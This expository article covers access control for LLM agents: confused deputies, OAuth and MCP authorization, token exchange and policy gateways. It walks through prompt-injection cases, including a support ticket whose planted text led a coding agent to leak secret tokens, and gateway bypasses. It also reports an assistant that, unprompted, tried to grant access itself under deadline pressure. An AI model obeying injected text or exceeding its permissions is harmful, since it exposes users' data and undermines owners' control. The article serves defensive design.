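# Access control for LLM agents acting on external systems

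## Agents, credentials and the two checks on a call

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools. Through those tools it can read a mailbox, close a ticket in an issue tracker, query a data warehouse or merge code. Access control determines who may perform which of these operations. Services such as code hosts and mail servers had access control long before agents. They identify the caller, look up what that caller may do, and then perform or refuse the request. Agents add a layer of software between the person and the service, and that layer can run its own check before sending the request.

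The target system is the service that receives the agent's call and holds the data or performs the action. The platform is the software that runs the agent and sends its calls to the target system. Two checks in a row do not always let through less than either one alone, though most people would expect them to. Whether they do depends on the arrangement, and finding out requires following a call to see what each check decides.

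### One call from request to result

Suppose that Dana, whose company keeps its work in an issue tracker, asks an agent for the open issues in project A. Her request takes this route:

Dana → platform → model → platform (first check) → tracker (second check) → platform → model → Dana

The platform places her words in the model's context, the running text that the model processes at each step, along with the operator's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model then outputs structured text that names a tool and gives values for its arguments, such as `list_issues` with `project = A` and `status = open`. It never contacts the tracker. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which presents a design for coding agents, calls this output a "tool proposal", an apt term because nothing has happened outside the model yet.

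Ordinary program code then picks up the proposal, and the platform runs the platform-side check. It decides, outside the model and before the call is sent, whether the call may proceed and in what form. If the platform refuses the call, nothing reaches the tracker and the model gets an error message. If it allows the call, it attaches a credential, which is the token, key or password that identifies the calling principal to the tracker. A principal is any person, agent or service that can hold permissions. The credential might represent Dana or the platform itself, and the difference matters a great deal.

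The tracker then performs the target-side check. It verifies the credential, identifies the principal that the credential represents, and looks up in its own records what that principal may do. Dana's conversation with the agent stays on the platform, so the tracker can't take her into account unless the credential or the request carries her identity. If the principal may read project A, the tracker returns the issues, the platform appends them to the context, and the model either answers Dana or proposes another call.

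A lookup goes through all of this too. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines a tool invocation as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information. By that definition, listing open issues needs authorization just as a deletion does, though the consequences of a mistake differ.

### The older vocabulary

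*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access to certain information. The tracker authenticates a request when it confirms that the token is genuine. A genuine token doesn't establish that its principal may read project A, so the tracker checks that separately, by applying an authorization that somebody made earlier.

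A system can record authorizations in two basic ways. The first is an access control list, which is attached to an object such as project A and lists the principals who may use it. The system checks each caller against the list. The second is a capability, which the caller holds. Saltzer and Schroeder describe it as an "unforgeable ticket" that names an object and proves that whoever presents it may use that object. The system does not check how the caller obtained the capability.

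The same paper sets out design principles, two of which come up constantly in work on agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object. For an agent, every route to a protected operation must therefore pass through the check, which is easy to get wrong. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two agent runtimes with an external gateway (a trusted component that checks and forwards calls) while leaving their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action through the built-in tools, and no request reached the gateway, so the gateway could not have blocked the action whatever its rules were.

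A program exercises ambient authority when it needs only to name an object and an operation, and the system allows the operation because of the program's identity. For example, a program that a user starts on an ordinary Unix or Windows machine can open any file the user can, just by giving the file's name. With a capability, by contrast, the permission comes with the reference to the object.

Suppose a platform attaches the same broad tracker token to every call. When the model names project C, the tracker allows the call if the token has access to that project, and nothing checks whether the person asking does. This failure is called the confused deputy problem, a term first applied to a compiler.

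### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had installed a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. So that it could do this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write files in SYSX.

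The company's billing file, BILL, was in SYSX too. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

Every check worked as designed. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to BILL, and it was. The user could not write to the file directly but achieved the same effect through the compiler. A confused deputy is a program that is led into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

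Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds none of them adequate. The compiler cannot refuse to write output files in other directories, because writing there is useful. It cannot refuse the name SYSX, because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to the directory might want output there. Refusing BILL by name protects only one of several sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy says the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. He concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write.

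Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities. Some applications needed more than two, and the idea did not extend neatly to things other than files. Hardy's remedy was capabilities. The compiler holds one for STAT, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to BILL has no capability for it to give, so the user cannot mount the attack, and nobody needs to inspect file names.

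An agent platform with its own account in the tracker closely resembles the compiler, because both use their own authority on resources that someone else names.

### What changes when a language model makes the calls

The compiler at least had fixed code, so a reviewer could in principle have found every place where it wrote a file. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent assembles its sequence of operations while it runs, from natural-language text that mixes instructions with what it has observed so far. Two runs of the same request may touch different data.

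This makes least privilege awkward to apply. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent asked to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right limits change. A phone app's developer knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions before anyone installs it, whereas an agent's task isn't defined until the user types the request.

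The other difference is where instructions come from. According to *aiAuthZ*, they may reach the model from the authorized user, from another user in a shared channel, or from a document, web page or tool result that the agent has retrieved. Prompt injection occurs when the agent follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. In the tracker, that text could be a line in an open issue's description with an instruction to copy another project's contents into a public comment. Anyone who can file an issue can write that line, and Dana's harmless request for open issues brings it into the model's context.

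Agents would be less useful if they ignored all instructions they came across in data. An agent summarizing an issue may read there that it depends on another issue, and sensibly read that one too. Christodorescu and colleagues see the same mechanism at work when an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker. The two cases differ in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have little reliable information about where text came from.

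The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explicitly links prompt injection to Hardy's problem. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises that defenders might do better to view prompt injection as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy" than as code injection. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's reason, which is that the model has no internal division between data and instruction and "there is only ever 'next token'". The news site The Record adds that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to LLMs. That seems right inside the model, since nobody can attach a capability to some of the words in a context and be sure that the model will respect it. But the fixes may still be useful around the model, where ordinary code determines what happens to each proposal.

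For the same reason, an instruction in the prompt ("only read projects A and B") is not a check, since the model may follow other text instead. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports 509 logged executions. In 25 of them, the model made the call even though it stated in the same response that the claim behind the request was a forgery. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not make the call once they had detected a forgery. None of the prompt-based defences in the study worked across all the models tested.

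*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites figures comparing the two approaches for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. When instructions in the prompt were the only control, the rate of unauthorized calls was between 48.5 and 68.5 per cent. An explicit list of allowed tools in the prompt reduced it to between 4 and 37 per cent. When a proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw them, the rate was zero. The design nearly guarantees that result, which doesn't show whether the model used its remaining tools on the right data. The result for the explicit list is more instructive because it shows that a clear written rule helps a lot but still fails often.

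Better models attempt forbidden actions less often. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reports a test of 27 models under injections that presented the forbidden action as part of the user's task. The cheaper models attempted it in 60 per cent of trials on average and the flagships in 19 per cent, with one flagship at zero. The test counted attempts in a sandbox rather than breaches, and the averages are reported without confidence intervals. Even if the figures are accurate, a low rate of attempts does not limit what an agent is able to do. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical monitor that correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests. An attacker will search for inputs in the other 1 per cent.

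A platform also does not authorize a call merely by offering the tool. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three agent toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer restrict which tools the model can use, which he calls "capability gating" (a different sense of the word from Saltzer and Schroeder's ticket). By default, none of them checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. In his demonstration, a scripted model output contained a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal path executed the call against a mock payment system. The same call failed once a small program compared the account with a list that the operator had stored outside the model's reach. The audit covers only defaults, and developers can add such a check, but the experiment shows that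 a platform-side check needs a rule that text in the context cannot change.

Zhou and Zhang draw a general distinction between influence and authority. A retrieved document may properly help the agent work out which project Dana means, but it cannot give the agent permission to open that project.

### Dana's reporting agent

So the platform has to hold a policy, and the tracker already holds one. For Dana they look like this:

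| | May read | May edit | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, in the tracker's records | A, B, C | A, B | 5 |
| Her reporting agent, in the platform's policy | A, B, D | A | 4 |

The second row is the agent's grant, meaning permission for stated operations on stated resources. Dana, and even more so her security department, would like to know the agent's effective access, meaning the operations that succeed after both checks.

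The two rows do not settle it, because the tracker checks the principal behind the credential and the table does not identify that principal. Whoever wrote the platform's policy probably meant four permissions against five as a reduction, but the rows do not show whether it is a reduction from everything the credential can reach or from everything Dana herself may do.

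## Whose authority the target system sees

An operator can connect Dana's reporting agent to the tracker with any of four kinds of credential. The first is a delegated token, which the platform receives when Dana signs in and allows it to call the tracker for her. The second is an account that an administrator creates for this one agent, with the permissions its job needs. The third is a service account that several agents and integrations share, so its permissions have to cover everything that any of them does. The fourth is the login of the person who built the agent, in which case everyone who uses the agent reaches the tracker as its builder.

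| Credential | What the tracker checks | What its log records | What bounds the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token delegated by Dana | Dana's permissions and the token's scopes | Dana, and also the agent if the token names it | Dana's access, narrowed by the scopes |
| The agent's own account | That account's permissions | The agent, but not who asked | Whatever an administrator gave the account |
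| Shared service account | The shared account's permissions | An account that several programs use | The combined access of all those programs |
| The builder's login | The builder's permissions | The builder, whoever asked | The builder's access |

Only the delegated token makes the tracker's response depend on which user makes the request. With the other three, the tracker returns the same response for a director and an intern, so any difference in their access has to come from the platform.

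In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes an assistant that changes people's permissions through a shared admin account. Each change looks legitimate because an administrator's account made it. When someone later asks why a colleague can see certain data, the log shows a service account but not who wanted or approved the change.

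### How a user delegates access

OAuth, a widely used authorization standard, lets Dana give the platform a token without giving it her password. In OAuth's terms, Dana is the resource owner, the platform is the client and the tracker is the resource server. A fourth party, the authorization server, signs Dana in, asks for her consent and issues the token. The tracker's vendor or Dana's employer may run it.

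MCP servers, which offer a service's operations to agents as tools, use a subset of OAuth when the platform reaches them over the web. Suppose the tracker's vendor runs one. Under the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the platform's first call goes like this:

1. The platform sends a request with no token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a metadata document.
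2. From that document the platform learns which authorization servers the tracker trusts. It picks one and fetches that server's own metadata, which lists the addresses for login and tokens.
3. The platform identifies itself. In the newer method, its identifier is a web address where the authorization server can read a description of it, so the two need no earlier dealings.
4. The platform creates a random secret and opens Dana's browser at the authorization server. It sends along a hash of the secret, the scopes it wants and the address of the server it intends to call.
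5. Dana signs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the platform with a code.
6. The platform checks that the code came from the authorization server it chose, then trades the code and the original secret for an access token.
7. The platform repeats its request with the token attached, and attaches the token to every later request.

The hash prevents anyone who intercepts the code in step 5 from redeeming it without the secret. The check in step 6 guards against a hostile authorization server that tries to obtain a code issued by an honest one. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) presents this check as the main change in the July revision, which made it required rather than encouraged. For now, though, authorization servers do not have to send their identifier, and the platform may proceed if the server neither sends one nor advertises that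 it will.

A scope is a limit, written into the token, on the kinds of operation the token can be used for. When the server refuses the first request, it can name the scopes that request needs, such as `files:read`, and the platform should ask for only those. If the server names none, the platform requests every scope listed in the server's metadata. Under the protocol, that list is meant to be minimal, but if a vendor lists every scope, a compliant platform will request them all.

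If the agent later needs a scope its token lacks, the server rejects the call and identifies the missing scope. The platform then requests a new token that covers the earlier scopes and the new one, so the token grants more access as the work goes on. Dissanayaka describes this as "human-clicked OAuth stretched over an autonomous caller". Dana consents at a particular moment, and the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later in ways she never pictured. OAuth can establish that her consent is valid, but not whether she would still want this particular call.

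A scope doesn't add to Dana's own permissions. If her token has a scope for reading issues, she still can't read project D, as long as the tracker checks her permissions as well as the scope. OAuth leaves the permission check to the tracker. If the tracker checked only the scope, Dana's token could read every project in the tracker, and the first row of the table would no longer be true.

The token also has an audience, the server it is intended for. The audience comes from the address that the platform sent in step 4, which the specification calls the `resource` parameter. If Dana's token had no audience, a malicious server that received it could send it on to another service that trusts the same authorization server, and a service that doesn't check the audience would accept it. Under the July revision, platforms must always send the parameter and servers must reject tokens that are not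 meant for them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, binding a token to its audience works only when the authorization server supports it, but the specification requires platforms to send the parameter either way.

### Why an MCP server may not forward Dana's token

If a different company runs the MCP server, the call has another leg:

platform → MCP server → tracker

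The protocol forbids token passthrough, in which the MCP server would forward Dana's token to the tracker. This would be the simplest design, and it would achieve the desired result of having the tracker identify Dana as the user. However, an MCP server must accept only tokens that an authorization server issued for it, and it must not forward those tokens.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes several risks of a token that works at both the MCP server and the tracker. Its holder can go straight to the tracker and avoid any rate limit or request check on the MCP server. The MCP server may be unable to read the token and so unable to tell its clients apart, and the tracker's log may attribute a request to someone other than the server that sent it. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one of them can use the tokens that arrive there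 to enter the others.

The MCP server can't pass Dana's token through to the tracker, so it needs a second token from the tracker's authorization server. The ban on passthrough doesn't determine whose authority that second token carries. The MCP server could ask Dana to sign in to the tracker and obtain a token for her, or it could check her first token carefully and then call the tracker with a service account. Both designs comply with the ban, but in the second one the requests no longer identify Dana to the tracker, and only the MCP server's code keeps her from using everything the account can access. Dissanayaka writes that separate authentication on each leg keeps authority from leaking from one system to another. That is true of Dana's token, but separate authentication doesn't prevent a server from using its own broad account on her behalf.

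Even a design that obtains tokens for each user is vulnerable if the MCP server uses the same client identity with the other service for every application that connects through it. Once Dana has approved that identity, the service's authorization server may leave a cookie in her browser and skip the consent page next time. An attacker can then register an application with the MCP server and send Dana a link that starts a new authorization. Her browser sends the cookie, no consent page appears, and the attacker receives the authorization code and can use the service as Dana. The Model Context Protocol guidance therefore requires the MCP server to obtain Dana's consent for each application before it contacts the other service.

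Not every MCP connection works this way, because authorization is optional in the protocol. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates with the platform through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, usually a key that someone stored there earlier. The key has whatever rights that person gave it.

### Tokens that name the agent and the task

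An MCP server can also get its second token without another login. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard RFC 8693, defines a request that exchanges one token for another. The MCP server sends Dana's token to an authorization server as the "subject token" and names the service it wants to call. It can also send a token for the agent, the "actor token". The authorization server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token for that service. In the standard's example, a front-end service exchanges a token for one that works at a back-end service for one minute.

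The new token can represent either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, it identifies only Dana, so the tracker cannot distinguish the agent from her within the rights the token carries. Under delegation, it identifies Dana as the person represented and the agent as the party acting for her. The tracker can then log both and apply a rule such as "an agent may never delete a project, even for someone who may". The authorization server decides whether to issue a token that identifies both.

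Naming the agent in the token limits the agent only if the tracker reads that field and has a rule for it, and the tracker's vendor may never have dealt with Dana's platform. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposal for a standard, notes that existing specifications supply useful parts but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, or to classify what kind of entity the actor is. For now, two organizations that both support token exchange may still identify agents differently in their tokens.

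The other gap is that scopes are coarse. A scope can express "read issues", but it is a poor tool for "read issues in A and B, and edit those in A". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), add a parameter that holds structured descriptions of the access a client wants. A description has a type, which the service's designers define, and can include fields for actions, locations, kinds of data and a specific resource. For Dana's agent, a tracker that supported the standard might accept this:

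```json
[
  {
    "type": "issue_tracker",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "locations": ["https://tracker.example/A",
                  "https://tracker.example/B"]
  },
  {
    "type": "issue_tracker",
    "actions": ["edit"],
    "locations": ["https://tracker.example/A"]
  }
]
```

The request needs two objects because every action in an object applies to every location in it. If the client used a single object with the actions `read` and `edit` and the locations A and B, it would be requesting four permissions, including edit access to B. Token exchange has the same problem on a larger scale, because a client that requests two scopes at two services is requesting both scopes at both services.

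The authorization server must reject any request containing a type or field it doesn't recognize, so that a misspelled limit isn't silently ignored. It is harder to determine whether one request asks for less access than another. Suppose a client holds a token for `write` and asks for one that permits `read`. In some services that is a reduction, because writing includes reading, and in others it is new access. Lodderstedt and colleagues give no general method for the comparison and leave it to each service. This matters for any platform whose operators want to promise that a new token is narrower than the old one.

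Vuppala combines the two standards in an example where an employee, Emily, wants to view a dashboard. Token exchange lets the application distinguish the agent's call from hers, and a rich authorization request specifies the one dashboard and the one action. Her organization still has to decide what Emily may delegate, and the application has to enforce that decision.

### Designs that apply both sets of limits

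Some services already combine the user's permissions with a separate limit on the software. When a GitHub App uses a user access token, it can do only what the user's permissions and the app's permissions both allow. The same app can also use an installation token, which carries the app's own permissions and is not tied to a user. An agent that connects through a GitHub App may therefore be limited by both sets of permissions or only by the app's, depending on the token.

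On every request, Box, a file-storage service, checks the caller's invitations to files and folders, the permissions inherited from parent folders, and the application's scopes. An administrator sets which scopes an agent's connection may request. An agent that signs in as a user can't open files that the user can't open, and if the administrator has allowed only reading, it can't edit files that the user can edit. The same holds when the agent runs on a Microsoft platform, because permissions in Microsoft's SharePoint don't replace Box's permissions on files in Box.

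The most elaborate published example comes from cloud network operations. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a "compound identity" that combines a token from the person who started or delegated the work, the agent's own identity, and the context, such as the incident that triggered the task and the time allowed for it. The system permits only what all three allow. An engineer's agent can query devices only if the engineer may do so, the agent's role includes that function, and the context rules are met. Those rules might require that an incident is open and that the agent touches no more than ten devices.

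Malik and colleagues report eight months of production use with more than 20 agents and 123 human users. They count no unauthorized writes, and the system blocked all 47 privilege-escalation attempts it detected. These figures are encouraging, but the researchers work for Microsoft and are reporting on their own system, and any attempt the system missed would not be in the count. The agents could also do little harm, because policy denied them every write to core platform services and network devices.

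When one of these agents decides that a configuration should change, it starts a playbook, a fixed workflow that people have written, reviewed and tested in advance. The playbook runs under a system identity and can hold write permissions that the agent can't obtain. This is a sensible way to keep a model from improvising changes to a router. But once the playbook starts, its actions are limited by its own identity's permissions instead of the intersection of human and agent permissions. The only other limits are the rules on which playbooks an agent may start and with which values. Business software has the same weakness. An agent signed in as Dana can start an automated workflow that runs with system-wide rights and may read records that Dana cannot.

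### Credentials with more authority than the user

The simplest way to get a demonstration working is to give the agent a powerful account. When Vuppala's team was testing an assistant meant to file access requests, a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. With an admin credential, it could have succeeded. In the design Vuppala recommends, the agent's connection can only check permissions. A separate service that the agent never controls holds the credential for changing them, and the application refuses any attempt by the agent to change permissions, however urgent the request sounds.

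A less visible version of the problem arises when an agent uses its builder's login. Suppose Dana builds the reporting agent, connects it to the tracker as herself and shares it with Omar, a contractor who may read only project A. Omar asks for the open issues in project C. The tracker receives a valid credential for Dana, who may read C, so it returns the issues and records Dana as the reader. If Dana later gains access to a confidential project, the agent Omar uses gains it the same day. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, a tool's connection can run on the credentials of each user or of the "maker", the person who built the agent. The maker option spares users a login and is harmless where every user may see everything the connection reaches, but it would be a serious mistake for an agent that reads Dana's mailbox.

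A database key can give an agent more authority than anyone involved has. Supabase, a database hosting service, supports row-level security, which controls the rows each user of an application may read or change. It also issues a service key that bypasses those rules, for trusted programs on a company's own servers. In 2025 the security firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a coding agent with that level of access. An attacker wrote instructions into an ordinary support ticket, and a developer later asked the agent to show the latest tickets. The agent read the attacker's text, fetched secret tokens from another table and wrote them into the ticket thread, where the attacker could read them. Row-level security would have stopped the attacker from reading that table directly, but it didn't stop the agent, because the database treated the agent's requests as coming from a principal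 exempt from the rules.

Supabase's MCP server has a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the thread but not from reading them. The July 2026 protocol revision makes it easier to add another safeguard, with a new mechanism that lets a tool pause and ask the user to confirm. In the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, welcomes the mechanism and gives the examples of a new project that will cost money and a query that would delete data. Such prompts should prevent some accidental charges and deletions. But the 2025 attack consisted of a read and an insertion, so a prompt that appears only before deletions would not have caught it. The query would also have run with the same privileges as before.

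### An identity for the agent or the user's own

For an interactive assistant, the case for using the user's identity is strong. The tracker already records what Dana may see and updates that record when she changes teams. An operator who gives the agent its own account has to reproduce those permissions on the platform, and if they get it wrong, the agent can show Dana a project she isn't allowed to see in the tracker. Box advises that assistants working on a person's files should act as that person, and that nobody should use a service account as a "hidden superuser" behind an interactive agent.

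Dana's identity can still give the agent too much access. A delegated token for a senior manager may reach salary files and board papers when the task is to summarize one ticket, and an injected instruction can use all of that access. Scopes can limit it only as finely as the service defines them. Malik and colleagues also list as a limitation that their compound identity needs the human to have an active session, which makes it hard to use for unattended work, such as responding to a network failure overnight.

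Scheduled and background work is better done under the agent's own account. Box suggests a service account for jobs such as extracting data from each file on upload, with access only to the folders the job needs. Such an account can have much narrower access than any employee's, and its log entries show that software acted. It becomes dangerous when people start sending requests to the same agent, because each of them can then use the account's access even if they lack that access themselves.

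Identifying both the agent and the person it acts for avoids much of this trade-off, where the target system supports it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed design tenets for agent identity. According to Biometric Update, they specify that the software that chooses an agent's next step should not also decide whether the agent may take it. That doesn't require one kind of identity over the other. But the software that permits or refuses calls can hardly apply a rule about agents if every call appears to come from a person, and it can't apply Omar's limits if every call appears to come from the same agent.

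Dana's reporting agent should probably use her delegated token while it is answering her questions. The tracker will then refuse access to project D, which the platform's policy permits but Dana's own permissions do not. The platform's policy also lets the agent edit only project A. Unless the token expresses that limit and the tracker can enforce it, the platform has to block an edit to project B before the request reaches the tracker.

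## How a platform-side check decides a call

The platform can block the edit to project B in a gateway, which can do more than allow or refuse a call. It can also cut a request down, hold it until a person approves it, or remove parts of the reply. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe a detailed design of this kind, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), which they built at the software company Redpanda. In a gateway like theirs, a call goes through these stages:

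proposed call → agent's identity → action and resource → matching rules → deny, hold or permit → narrower request → credential → tracker → filtered reply → model

The gateway also logs what it decided and what it changed.

### Identity, action and resource

The gateway first identifies the calling agent. It has to get the agent's identity from the platform because the model writes the call's arguments, and an injected instruction could make it name an agent with wider permissions. In OBPE, the data owner's policy sets the most any agent may do, and a separate policy reduces that for a particular agent. A call with no identity would face only the owner's broader policy, so OBPE stops any call whose agent it can't identify.

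If several people share an agent, the gateway also needs to know which user is behind each call. In *aiAuthZ*, each user signs every message with a secret key, and the gateway ties a tool call to the latest message it has verified. The paper's author rebuilt nine attacks from a published red-teaming study. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked arguments but not users blocked four. In the other five, the attacker asked for a tool that the agent's owner legitimately uses, such as a shell, and a check that can't tell the two people apart must allow the tool for both or refuse it to both. The author reimplemented the arguments-only design, so the result is stronger evidence that checking identity helps than that any rival product falls short. Signing doesn't stop an instruction planted in one of Dana's issues, because the agent reads that text while working for Dana and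 the resulting call carries her identity.

Next, the gateway translates the call into the terms that the policy uses. The agent may propose `update_issue` with `id = 4821`, whereas the policy has rules about editing and about projects. A connector, which is code for one target system, determines that the tool performs an edit and that issue 4821 is in project B. The tracker may also have a tool for bulk changes and another for closing issues. If the connector's author overlooks one of these, a rule against editing never matches calls to that tool. Millstone and colleagues therefore require operators to refuse or otherwise control any operation that the connector doesn't cover.

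### Matching the rules

OBPE writes its basic rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Here is part of a policy for Dana's agent, with one extra rule that protects locked issues:

```cedar
// The reporting agent may read and edit issues in project A.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"dana-reporting",
  action in [Action::"read", Action::"edit"],
  resource in Project::"A"
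);

// No agent may edit a locked issue.
forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"edit",
  resource is Issue
)
when { resource.locked };
```

Cedar evaluates every rule against the request. It allows the request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. Otherwise it denies the request, including when no rule applies.

If the agent tries to edit a locked issue in project A, both rules apply, and Cedar denies the edit because the `forbid` rule overrides the `permit` rule. If the issue is unlocked, only the `permit` rule applies, and Cedar allows the edit. If the agent tries to edit an unlocked issue in project B, neither rule applies, so Cedar denies the edit by default. If Cedar allowed requests by default, the agent could use every tool the tracker's vendor added until somebody noticed the tool and wrote a rule forbidding it.

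The order of the rules doesn't matter. AWS reports that it has used automated reasoning to prove this, and to prove that requests are denied by default and that `forbid` overrides `permit`. A security team can therefore add a prohibition without reading every permission other teams have written. An exception to a prohibition doesn't grant permission. If the rule above ended with "unless the agent belongs to the support team", a support agent would still need a `permit` rule to edit a locked issue.

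If an issue has no `locked` attribute, Cedar can't evaluate the condition, so it skips the rule and reports an error. Skipping a faulty `permit` rule can only lead to a refusal, but skipping a faulty `forbid` rule removes a prohibition, and here the edit would go ahead. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour so that one bad rule among a hundred good ones could not make an application refuse every request. The application can read the error report and decide differently, as OBPE does by refusing the call if evaluation fails. That seems better for an agent, which can usually report a refusal and carry on, whereas nobody may notice a missing prohibition until someone exploits it.

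### Deny or hold

After a denial, the gateway sends nothing to the tracker and returns an error to the model. Designers disagree about how much the error should reveal. OBPE returns no rule names or reasons, while *aiAuthZ* returns a specific reason, such as `path_denied:/etc/passwd`. Pan and Hou argue in *Agent-First Tool APIs* (2026) that errors should include the cause, possible alternatives and a suggested correction so that an agent can repair its own call. This detail helps an agent that has misspelled a project name, but it also helps an agent following an attacker's text search for a route that the policy allows. A sensible compromise would be to explain malformed calls fully, give only a general message for forbidden ones, and record the rule in the log.

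Some calls fall within the agent's permissions but still need a person's decision. In one of OBPE's example policies, an update to a highest-priority issue waits for the on-call lead's approval. Pan and Hou's system, which they run in production with 85 tools, raises a call's risk level if the call affects more than ten items or can't be undone, and asks for approval when the level is above a threshold. Without the option to hold a call, an operator has to refuse useful work or let risky work through. If the operator instead told the model to ask first, the model would decide whether to ask.

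A hold is safe only if the approver's decision applies to exactly the request that the gateway stored. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a harmless edit and send a different one. The agent must also have no access to the channel that carries the approval, and the call should fail if nobody answers by the deadline. Millstone and colleagues say Redpanda's production system does all this. The software they released can hold a call but never sends it afterwards, so their trial provides no evidence about approvals.

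### Sending the request and filtering the reply

If an agent requests every open issue in a tracker, a gateway that can only allow or refuse the call must either expose every project or return nothing. OBPE can instead add a condition that limits the search to permitted projects, and it can lower the maximum number of results. It enforces that maximum again on the reply, in case the tracker did not apply it.

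Changing a write is harder. Suppose the agent may set an issue's status but not its priority, and it sends an update with both. The gateway can remove the priority from the update only if the tracker leaves omitted fields unchanged. If the tracker resets omitted fields to a default, removing the priority from the update would reset the issue's priority, so the gateway has to refuse the whole update.

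The gateway attaches the credential only after these steps. If the agent had it earlier, it could call the tracker directly with a single shell command and bypass all of them. In *aiAuthZ*, the agent can write a placeholder where a secret belongs, and the gateway replaces it with the secret after authorizing the call.

The gateway also has to send the same request that it checked. This can go wrong when a gateway converts an MCP call into an ordinary web request, because it builds the address, query and headers from text that the model supplied. The Agentic AI Foundation describes research on four gateways (Higress, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Unla) in which tool arguments could alter other parts of the outgoing request. By default, the *aiAuthZ* gateway returns a verdict to the software that runs the agent instead of sending the request itself, so it relies on that software to make the same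 call that it submitted for checking.

The reply then comes back through the gateway. OBPE first removes whole records, then removes fields, and finally masks patterns such as credentials in the remaining text. Records have to come first because a rule may depend on a field that the agent isn't allowed to see. For example, if the agent may receive only issues assigned to Dana's team, the gateway can't apply that rule once it has removed the assignee. Without filtering, an agent with permission to read an issue would also see any password pasted into its description.

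To remove a field from a reply, the gateway has to know where the field is. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, only 234 of which declared the structure of their output. For any other tool, somebody has to describe that structure and keep the description correct as the tool changes. Filtering can also mislead the user. If Dana asks how many issues are open and the gateway removes half of them, the agent may give her the smaller number as the total. A warning would prevent the mistake but reveal that hidden issues exist.

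The gateway's log can record which agent made the call, whose request it was working on, which rule decided the call and what the gateway changed. If the tracker's log records only the account that made the call, it has none of this information. When an update arrives with a field missing, nobody can tell from the tracker alone whether the agent left it out or the gateway removed it. In *aiAuthZ*, each log entry includes a hash of the one before, so anyone who later edits or deletes an entry breaks the chain. Someone with enough access could still rebuild the entire log. To detect that, the operator has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

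### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

A platform can also leave forbidden tools off the list that the model receives, so the model wastes fewer attempts on calls that will fail. But if the server still accepts calls to a hidden tool, anyone who knows the tool's name can use it.

This happened in mcp-server-kubernetes, an MCP server for managing clusters of machines that run applications. Its documentation presented three settings as access controls, including one that allowed only read-only tools. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46519*, which describes the control as "effectively cosmetic", versions before 3.6.0 applied the settings when a client asked for the list of tools but not when it called one. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026) lists the flaw under the date 21 May. Because the project is open source, an attacker can look up the name of a hidden tool and put it in text that the agent reads.

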